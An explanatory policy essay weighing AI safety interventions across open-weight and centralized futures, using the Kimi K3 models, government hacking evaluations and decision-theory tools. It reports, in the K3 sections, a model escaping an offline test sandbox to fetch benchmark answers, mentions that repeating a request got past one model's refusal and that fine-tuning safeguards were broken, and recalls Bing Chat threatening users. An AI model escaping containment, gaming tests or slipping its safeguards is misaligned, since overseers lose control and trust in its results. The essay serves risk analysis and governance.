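# Do AI safety interventions hold up in both an open-weight world and a centralized one?

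## Open-weight models, central providers and the two worlds compared

AI safety interventions are steps that companies, governments and researchers take to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and some companies release a new model to a few users before everyone else. Governments ask companies to report how much computing power large training runs use. Researchers keep databases of incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Most of these interventions work through someone who controls access to the model and can still intervene, and whether there is such a person depends on who has a copy. Advocates nevertheless often recommend all of them however AI develops.

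### Weights, and two ways of using a model

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, converts text into numbers, multiplies them by a very large set of other numbers called weights, or parameters, and turns the result into a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). To set the weights, a training program compares the model's predictions with real text, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. Training a leading model takes a large data centre. After training, anyone who has the file of weights and some freely available software can run the model.

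Holders of the weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little but can alter the model's behaviour a lot. It can adapt the model to almost any application, as the news site Transformer points out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Changing released weights so that the model behaves differently, whether by fine-tuning or another method, is called tampering.

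Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model's weights stay with its developer. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can replicate the work. Few releases go that far. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires. The distinction matters less for safety, because running or altering a model requires its weights but not its training data.

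A user can run a model's weights on their own machine ("locally") or send requests over the internet to a provider's machines, through a chat app or an API (the interface that other software uses). When a model runs locally, its inputs and outputs never leave the user's hardware. Requests to a hosted model all pass through the provider's computers, and the provider can log, screen or refuse them. It can also close the user's account or replace the model overnight. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, describes the benefits and drawbacks of open weights. Users get privacy and a model that they can adapt and that no provider can alter or retire. The developer permanently gives up the ability to monitor use, control access, improve safeguards as people find holes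 in them, and withdraw the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes the same trade-off, saying that open weights are the only way for a user to truly own an AI, but also remove any chance of keeping it from criminals.

### One model from training to discovered harm

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint test of the model's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot could still have withheld the weights if the results had alarmed it, but it published them. In August, K3 escaped a test sandbox that testers had cut off from the internet and looked up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut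 its hacking skills*. By then Moonshot could do nothing about the copies already released and could only build the next model differently.

For the next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI trained K3 further, using substantially more computing power for this later stage, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It also removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, against 90.5% for a version without the cuts and 33.3% for K3. Moonshot opened the model to users of its apps and API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that the model was open-weight only in intention until the weights arrived. For those twelve days, Moonshot had every control that a closed provider has.

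| Stage | What happened with K3.1 Pro | Who could still act |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Moonshot trained K3 further and left out cyberattack material | Moonshot, its suppliers of chips and computing power, and governments that regulate those suppliers |
| Testing | Moonshot measured exploit-writing with and without the cuts | Moonshot, and any outside tester it let in |
| Hosted release, 23 October | Users reached the model through Moonshot's service | Moonshot, by screening requests, closing accounts or withdrawing the model |
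| Publication of weights, 4 November | Anyone could download the file | Moonshot, up to the moment of upload |
| Use | Copies run on machines that Moonshot cannot see | Whoever runs the copy, and cloud companies that rent out the machines |
| Discovered harm | Testers and attackers learn what the model can do | People who defend the likely targets |

Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which the company Z.ai released in August 2026, illustrates the bottom row. Firefox's source code is public, so a security fix becomes visible there before users receive the update that contains it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, published at the end of October, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes and got working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. If the model had been closed, its provider could have started watching for such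 requests and blocked them. With GLM-5.3, it is Mozilla that can still change the outcome, by shortening the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

### Four questions that separate the two worlds

The two worlds are extreme test cases. In the open-weight world, very many separate users run capable models on hardware they control. In the centralized world, a few providers hold all the most capable models and decide who may use them.

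| | Open-weight world | Centralized world |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | Anyone who cared to download them | A few providers |
| Where does the model run? | On very many users' own or rented machines | In data centres under the providers' control |
| How many parties must cooperate for a rule to bind? | Nearly every holder | A handful of companies |
| Can anyone undo a release? | No | The provider can, by ending access |

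Regulators first notice the difference in how many parties they must deal with. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from two models of the American developer Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). An order to one company was enough, and it was easy to reverse. Washington had lifted the controls by 9 July, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington research institute FDD. Nobody could write a comparable order for a model already on thousands of disks. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work in that setting, but only at the right chokepoints.

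Even in the centralized world, a provider can only partly undo a release. Withdrawing a model stops future use, but it does not remove malware the model has already written or text that other developers have saved and trained on. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, Moonshot copied some of a closed model's ability from its ordinary answers, without obtaining its weights.

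### What running a model locally takes

"Anyone can download it" and "anyone can run it" are different claims. To run at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in fast memory, and the amount follows from a short formula:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Users often round the weights to 4 bits, which lowers quality somewhat and cuts the memory needed to a quarter. At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 500 GB. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which take 1,400 GB at 4 bits. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory, so K3's weights alone would need eighteen of them, and the text it processes would need more memory. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained K3, so it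 needs about the same.

Most open-weight models are far smaller. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reviews releases from early 2026, whose published sizes range from 3 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Roughly what that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige 4.1 3B | 3 billion | 1.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Sarvam 30B | 30 billion | 15 GB | A good gaming graphics card |
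| Sarvam 105B | 105 billion | 53 GB | A workstation, or a desktop with unusually large memory |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 200 GB | A server with several data-centre chips |
| Ling 2.5 1T | 1 trillion | 500 GB | A full eight-chip server |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Several linked servers |

Many of the largest models, including K3, are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This reduces computation, so the model answers faster and more cheaply than its size suggests. It does not reduce memory use in the same way, because all the weights have to be available in case the next token uses a different fraction.

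So companies, universities, governments and well-funded criminal groups can run a leading open-weight model locally, but most individuals cannot. For any given level of ability, that barrier does not last long. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025, on its *Open-weight models* page, that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best systems from at most a year earlier. A skill that only a closed provider can offer today may be available to anyone with a server in about six months, and to anyone with a gaming PC in about a year.

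### Hard cases

Because K3 is so large, most people who use it will rent it by the token from a company that has the servers. If a few cloud hosts end up serving nearly everyone, the model will be open-weight in who may hold it but close to centralized in where it runs. A rule that binds the hosts would then reach most ordinary users. Moonshot also has some contractual control over hosts, since K3's licence requires qualifying businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, TechInformed reports. This requirement doesn't apply to internal use. Anyone who wants to avoid the hosts can still take the weights elsewhere, and no host can undo the release. This case therefore resembles the centralized world for careless or casual misuse, but not for a determined and well-equipped attacker, so an intervention that depends on hosts should be credited only for its effect on casual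 users.

A stolen closed model mixes the two worlds differently. The thief has escaped every control and the theft cannot be reversed, but everyone else still has to go through the provider. The situation stays close to the centralized world as long as the thief keeps the file private, which a thief with military or commercial aims has every reason to do. It becomes the open-weight world once someone posts the file publicly. Governments have begun to treat such theft as a security matter. RANE reports that Chinese officials have discussed making the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offence under the country's National Security Law.

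A closed model that its developer uses only in-house is, by all four questions, as centralized as a model can be, with one holder, one site, one party to bind and nothing to recall. But centralization usually helps because outsiders know whom to regulate and for what, and in this case they may not know that the model exists. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) says his primary concern is authoritarian governments building models more powerful than America's, and that whether they release the weights is irrelevant to that danger. In either world, an intervention that begins at release does not affect a model that is kept in-house.

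### Where the present stands

Commercial use is concentrated. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' API use in production. Its author works for Reflection, which has a stake in open models, but the figure is consistent with the rest of the evidence. The ranking by ability is more mixed. According to Mozilla, the top four models on a widely used index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open.

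The two worlds therefore exist side by side, with the newest abilities found only in closed models and abilities a few months older also available in open-weight ones. The capability gap is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It determines how long centralized controls remain effective against any particular danger.

#### The UK study of July 2026

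AISI's study is the fullest public measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models in one dangerous ability, hacking. The institute tested two open-weight models that were contenders for the lead when released, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro (April 2026), and looked for the closed models whose scores they matched.

One part consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a single skill such as finding a flaw in a program, exploiting it or breaking a cipher. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would typically need to solve them: 18 were for someone technical with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years in the field and 8 for an expert with more. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which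 had come out four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it. AISI chose the 70 tasks from its current set of 96 to allow comparison with older results. With the full set and a much larger token budget, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack on its own. AISI described one in detail, "The Last Ones", which imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model not quite seven months older, and stalled at around step 11. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was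 not a leading model for hacking even when new. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer ranges, and it cannot tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task.

Together, these results put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

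The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so the actual bills may have differed. Safeguards hardly interfered with the runs. V4-Pro occasionally refused a request, but repeating it was enough to get the model to comply.

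AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underrates them slightly. The ranges have no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there overstates how well a model would do against a well-run company. The study also covers only hacking. The most important limit is that the lag of four to seven months was measured against closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI said explicitly that its result could not predict when open models would repeat them.

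#### Later measurements

Days later, a joint US-UK test of Kimi K3 compared it with those stronger closed models. The testers used ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how far a model gets from triggering a flaw to taking over the machine. According to The Decoder's summary, K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading US models averaged 76%. K3 never reached the last stage, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones", K3 averaged 17 steps, GLM-5.2 11 and the leading US models 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the testers concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself when someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They called the work preliminary, and the way K3 was hosted limited them to a selection of tests.

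These numbers measure the gap in ability, not in months. When closed models improve sharply, as in April 2026, an open model may be only half a year behind and still fail completely at something the leading models do half the time. The gap also depends on the skill. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that K3 replaced Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for front-end coding within a day of K3's release. The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the unevenness, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and a model trained on its models' answers would therefore learn coding but not exploits. This is a guess, and Moonshot soon overcame whatever had limited K3. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had matched the June Claude Mythos 5 model on three new ranges with stronger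 defences. Neither model completed the hardest range.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, measured the gap in general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open model, he counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model had the same score on a common index and the release of the open model's weights. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model that led the American open models, was 175 days behind when its weights were released on 1 December 2026. These release-day figures show the gap at its narrowest, because the lag grows until a better open model comes out. K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, when there was still no better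 open model.

| Measurement | Basis | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks and cyber ranges | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Three new cyber ranges | About 5 months (June to November) |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Epoch AI's index of general ability | 4 months on average |
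| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Index of general ability | 64 days at release, 93 a month later |

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, while *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averaged over the models released since January. The outlier is a post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks. Open models trail by four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on the eight with private questions. This is probably because public questions end up in training data or developers tune their models towards them. If so, indices based on public tests understate the gap. Every row may also understate it by counting from a closed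 model's release, since, as Raschka notes, the laboratories may have had the same ability earlier in private models. For late 2026, a fair estimate of the gap between public releases is three to seven months, wider for hacking than for most things. The gap is somewhat longer when measured from when the ability first existed.

### Towards or away from open release

Most of the capable open-weight models come from China, as Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, so the gap in coming years depends heavily on what Chinese companies choose to publish and what Beijing allows. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* gives good reasons Chinese companies have had to be open, including goodwill abroad, customers for Chinese cloud services, investor attention, and a chip shortage that makes it hard to serve many users while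 training the next model. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, add that the United States has no legal tools for regulating weights once they are public.

During 2026 the Chinese government's support for open weights became conditional. In early July the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Ten days later, in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also warned about the speed of AI's advance. By August Cheung and Wang saw a tiered policy taking shape, with free release for basic abilities, a security review for the most advanced, and domestic use only for the most sensitive. In October Beijing announced draft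 export controls, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* took as a signal that the long embrace of open weights may be ending. These are still only drafts and signals, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November despite them.

American policy has changed less, and if anything in the opposite direction. Officials considered banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from technology companies dated 24 July, defended open weights as the successor to open-source software. Amodei wrote three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it, and a major American laboratory resumed releasing weights within the same six weeks. The June order against Anthropic's models may also have helped open-weight models. Writers at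 Lawfare judged that the order had damaged trust in American providers abroad and that the damage would be difficult to repair. They noted that the defence contractor Palantir was advising customers to protect themselves with open-weight models.

If Beijing's tiers take hold, the most likely result is that open-weight models lag further behind the best closed ones, while less capable models are still released openly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a similar policy on safety grounds, with a model's openness depending on its assessed risk. Such a policy can only restrict models whose weights haven't been published. A single upload is enough to bring a capability into the open-weight world, and its effects fade slowly. K3.1 Pro will remain usable wherever someone has a copy, and it will become less important only as better models and better defences overtake it.

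## What makes an intervention robust across futures

Anyone who recommends capability tests or incident databases "however AI develops" is claiming that they are robust. Checking that claim requires a definition of "robust", because an intervention can be robust in one sense but not in another.

### Four meanings of "robust"

In the strictest sense, a robust intervention is the best available option in every future. Decision theorists call this dominance. Dominance rarely settles a real argument, because few people keep defending an option that is worse than another in every future.

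More often, people call an intervention robust if it meets a minimum acceptable standard in every future considered, even if something else would have done better. From here on, "robust" has this meaning unless otherwise noted.

An option's regret in a given future is how much less value it produces than the option that would have been best in that future. The least-regret choice is the option whose largest regret across all the futures is smallest. The rule goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage.

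Policy papers also often call measures "no-regret", which sounds like "robust" but is a different test. A measure is no-regret if its benefits at least cover its cost in every future. This test compares the measure only with doing nothing, so a measure can pass even if the same money would do much more good elsewhere.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. A, B and C are interventions that cost the same, and the first two columns show how much harm each one prevents in each world, in arbitrary units.

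| | Centralized world | Open-weight world | Average at equal odds | Largest regret | Worst case | Value retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 2 | **6.5** | 5 | 2 | 0.18 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | **4** | 4 | 0.57 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | **5** | 0.71 |

No option is best in both worlds. Someone who gives the two worlds equal odds should pick A, which has the highest average value, (11 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6.5. Someone who wants to minimize the largest regret should pick B. It falls short of the best option by 11 − 7 = 4 in the centralized world and 7 − 4 = 3 in the open-weight world, so its largest regret is 4, compared with 5 for A and 6 for C. Someone who cares only about the worst case should pick C, which is worth at least 5 in either world.

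Each rule is reasonable, but each has a weakness. The average depends on the odds, and A beats C only if the centralized world has a chance of more than 5/11, or about 45%. The least-regret rule picks B, which doesn't have the highest average at any odds. Regret also depends on which other options are on the list. Without C, the best option in the open-weight world would be B at 4, A's largest regret would fall to 2, and the least-regret choice would switch from B to A, even though neither option had changed.

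Which interventions are robust depends on the acceptable minimum. B and C are both robust if it is 4, but only C is if it is 5. Whether an intervention is no-regret depends on its cost. If each one costs the equivalent of 3 units, A is not no-regret, because it is a loss in the open-weight world. If each costs 1 unit, all three are no-regret.

Governments also rarely have to choose just one option. If the values add up, A and C together prevent 16 units of harm in the centralized world and 9 in the open-weight world, more in each world than any single option prevents. So people who advocate a package of interventions may be right about the package even if they are wrong about one of its parts.

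The last column divides an intervention's value in its worse world by its value in its better one. The ratio is 2/11 (0.18) for A, 4/7 (0.57) for B and 5/7 (0.71) for C. It measures how much an intervention depends on one world, but not how much harm the intervention prevents. An intervention D worth 1 in both worlds would have a ratio of 1, yet A would prevent twice as much harm in its worse world as D would in either.

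### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), working at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a way to look for acceptable strategies instead of best ones in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They designed this method, robust decision making, for cases where analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. These conditions are called deep uncertainty, and all three apply to open-weight AI.

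In this method, people first list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the measures by which they would judge success, and the possible relationships between these. A computer then generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one guess about how the world works with one strategy, and searches them for futures in which a proposed strategy does badly. People look at what those futures have in common, change the strategy, and run the search again. A strategy gains support when the search doesn't find a future in which it does badly.

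Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They found that no fixed strategy was robust, whether it continued present policy or began a crash effort. The most successful strategy, which they called Safety Valve, set an environmental milestone but relaxed it if meeting it proved too expensive. They concluded that robust strategies are often adaptive, which means they change in response to new information. An AI policy could also adapt, for example by requiring hospitals and banks to install security updates faster once open-weight models come within three months of the best closed ones at hacking.

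Very little AI policy has gone through this procedure. In *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, Drescher (2026) proposes building such a model and reports having seen no similar computational work in the field. Instead, experts judge policies against a handful of written scenarios.

### The Centre for Future Generations exercise

The most relevant exercise of that sort is *AI Preparedness*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. It started from a list of over forty policy options for Europe and tested them against five scenarios. In "Plateau", progress slows and open-weight models spread. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate and open-weight models face growing restrictions. The other three are "Arms Race", in which the United States and China compete; "Diplomacy", in which countries cooperate after a serious incident or credible evidence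 of catastrophic risk; and "Takeoff", in which AI automates its own improvement.

Seven CFG staff members independently assessed every option. They scored its urgency, political tractability and difficulty from 1 to 3, and judged in which scenarios it would be especially valuable and in which it might backfire. Each evaluator also gave an overall confidence rating and picked a top ten. CFG kept twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with high confidence ratings and many top-ten votes. If three or more evaluators saw serious downsides in particular scenarios, CFG flagged the option as potentially controversial.

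For each of the twenty, CFG describes in words how the option fares in each scenario. Six of them bear most directly on safety:

| Option | Plateau | Big AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research to harden models against misuse, especially open-weight ones | Critical | Less urgent |
| AI-powered cyber defence | Valuable | Essential |
| AI expertise inside government | Valuable, but lower stakes | Important |
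| Basic research on AI safety | Valuable, but less urgent | Important |
| Promoting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Valuable | Critical |
| Technology for verifying international agreements | Less immediately needed | Moderate value |

CFG rates hardening critical in the Plateau scenario because open-weight models spread there and misuse grows as they do. In Big AI, restrictions already limit access to such models. Judging by CFG's wording, hardening is the only one of the twenty options that it clearly rates higher in Plateau than in Big AI, while it rates roughly fifteen higher in Big AI.

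The two scenarios differ in how fast AI improves as well as in who holds the models, so the ratings don't by themselves show that most policies matter more in a centralized world. In Plateau, AI stops improving quickly, and CFG often gives slower progress as its reason for a lower rating. The open-weight models of late 2026 came without any such slowdown. In a scenario with fast progress and open weights, many policies would probably have rated higher than they did in Plateau, especially cyber defence.

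The ratings also measure how much a problem would matter, not how well the intervention would work. CFG accepts that it may be technically impossible to prevent misuse of a model whose weights are public. In one ending of the Plateau story in CFG's *The future of AI*, hardening is critical but fails. A fictional American company releases a powerful model with safeguards built to withstand malicious fine-tuning. The safeguards hold at first, but by December 2027 a research collective has broken them without weakening the model, and uncensored copies drive a wave of automated hacking.

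The choice of scenarios also limits the results. CFG built them from nine yes-or-no factors, which allow 512 combinations, and then discarded or merged most of these. It left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, though it didn't consider these futures unlikely. The exercise therefore can't show whether money spent on hardening would be wasted if open models turned out to be fairly harmless, which is what the no-regret test is meant to determine.

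This kind of scoring shows when a recommendation depends on which future is assumed, as when an evaluator rates an option "critical" under one future and "less urgent" under another. The scores can't show how much value an option keeps from one future to another, because nobody knows how many times more "critical" is than "less urgent". CFG describes its scores as indicative, all seven evaluators worked for CFG, and options had to have value across scenarios to be included, so the list of twenty isn't evidence that safety policies in general are robust. Compute reporting, incident databases and staged release aren't separate options on the list, and risk assessment is covered mainly through the code of practice.

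### Why people recommend gathering information first

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the best-developed argument for such measures under uncertainty. It responds to politicians, investors and academics who wanted regulators to wait for solid evidence of harm. Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that requiring strong evidence before acting can prevent that evidence from ever appearing.

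Casper and colleagues give several reasons to expect the existing evidence to be skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers couldn't learn from it. Some harms are much easier to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster has no earlier cases to study. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings. The companies that regulation would affect also produce or fund much of the research. Casper and colleagues compare this with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which called for more research to delay rules.

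They propose starting with rules that make developers produce information, and leaving restrictions on what developers may build until later. They list fifteen such regulatory goals and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States all have substantial room to adopt more of them. They also defend using computing power and cost as thresholds for regulation.

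Some opponents of Casper and colleagues want much the same information. One of the main targets of their criticism is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who say that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence but also call for evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and object only that the article gives regulators no particular role. Some opponents of restrictions on open weights also support such measures. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, counts testing before release and staged deployment as a useful first filter, and includes incident-reporting duties among the defences against large-scale misuse.

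This breadth of agreement is probably why these interventions have a reputation for being robust. Information looks useful in any future, and collecting it commits nobody to a view about which future is coming. Decision theory adds a condition, however:

value of information = chance that it changes a decision × harm that the changed decision prevents − cost of gathering it

Information has no value, however accurate it is, if nobody would or could act differently because of it. Casper and colleagues show convincingly that much important information will not exist unless governments require it. They say less about what anyone can still do with that information once a model is public. Legislators can use it to regulate the next model even if they can't recall the last one, but its value then depends on whether the next model resembles the last and whether the law is in place before that model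 is released.

### Signal, decider, lever

For an intervention that works by finding something out, the condition becomes a test with three parts. Someone must detect the danger or the harm. The information must reach a person or organisation with the power to respond and some reason to do so. And the responses available to them must still work. If any of these is missing in a given world, the intervention prevents no harm there.

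Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why timing matters. When the British and American test results came out, Moonshot could still withhold the weights, but it released them anyway, which shows that a developer able to hold back a model may choose not to. By the time of the sandbox escape in August, the company no longer had any way to intervene.

| Step | How it tends to fail in the centralized world | How it tends to fail in the open-weight world |
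|---|---|---|
| Signal | The provider sees the misuse in its logs and keeps quiet | Nobody sees what happens on private machines |
| Decider | The few companies that could act have commercial reasons not to | Thousands of holders would have to act, and some of them are the attackers |
| Lever | The provider acts after the damage is done | Nobody can withdraw the model, so only measures such as patching or guarding the targets remain |

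Because every step has to succeed, the chances multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in the centralized world an intervention produces a signal 90% of the time, 90% of signals reach a willing decider, and the lever then works 80% of the time. The intervention succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 65% of cases. If the signal is just as reliable in the open-weight world but the other two chances fall to 50% and 20%, it succeeds in only 9% of cases. It then retains about 14% of its value, assuming that a success prevents as much harm in either world. A perfect signal would raise the 9% only to 10%, while a lever that worked 60% of the time would raise it to 27%. Adapting an intervention should therefore start with its weakest step, which in the open-weight world will often be the lever rather than the signal.

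The test misses harm that an evaluation can prevent without ever producing an alarming result. A developer that expects outsiders to examine its model may train it more carefully, but only while the developer has something to lose, such as customers or a licence to operate.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, reaches a similar conclusion by applying robust decision making to leading AI companies' published safety policies. These policies contain clear triggers, such as a level of ability at which a company must add safeguards or hold back a model, but they cover only decisions inside a single company. If prevention fails, the cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies that would have to respond don't know what the others intend to do. Mengesha wants organisations to disclose both their triggers and how they would decide what to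 do in response to a signal.

The proposed remedy is a public registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan stating which threshold would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Some might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. The registry would mainly help with the decider step, where the open-weight world needs the most help because so many parties have to act. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute jointly to avert a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know what the danger threshold was, even among those who wanted it to succeed.

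Writing out the full chain also guards against vagueness. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and to keep asking what happens next. Its example is legal liability for AI companies. In a story where one company leads a rival by two months and isn't sure that it controls its own system, liability might have prevented some earlier releases, but it does nothing about the choice the company now faces. Success in one story proves little, and the group warns against anchoring on a single scenario. It asks for policies that would also work in many others.

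### Whether two worlds are enough

Two scenarios are far too few by the standards of robust decision making. Lempert and colleagues say that any small number of stories about the future is bound to be wrong. Drescher makes the same complaint about AI governance, using the example of a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Three kinds of Chinese action and four outcomes for the chip factories make twelve combinations, and the number grows with different assumptions about what the US government had stockpiled and how the Dutch government would treat exports of chip-making machines.

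Testing an intervention in only two worlds can still refute the claim that it helps however AI develops, because one plausible future in which it doesn't help is a counterexample. Robust decision making uses computer searches to find such futures. The open-weight and centralized worlds are good places to look because they differ in who has the model and can still act, which these interventions depend on. Passing in both worlds is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the intervention works whoever holds the weights, not how it would fare in an arms race or a sudden acceleration.

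Most real futures will lie between the open-weight and centralized extremes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) predicts that a good future will contain a balance of proprietary and open-weight models, and *Beyond the Binary* reports signs of similar tiered openness in Beijing's plans. If an intervention's value rises or falls steadily as models become more open, its value in any mixture lies between its values at the two extremes, so testing the extremes is enough.

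The exception is an intervention that does worse in a mixed world than in a fully centralized or fully open-weight one. Suppose that providers report misuse of their models, and the number of reports falls by half. In a fully centralized world, this would be good news. In a fully open-weight world, nobody would take the number seriously. In a mixed world, the misusers may have moved to downloaded models, and a government that trusts the number will relax just as misuse becomes harder to see. Any intervention that counts what happens at the providers has this problem, and evaluating it separately in the two extreme worlds would not reveal it.

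### Policies that change which world arrives

The worked example treated the odds of the two worlds as given. Lempert and colleagues also place uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control. That assumption is reasonable for the weather, but governments partly influence whether companies release weights.

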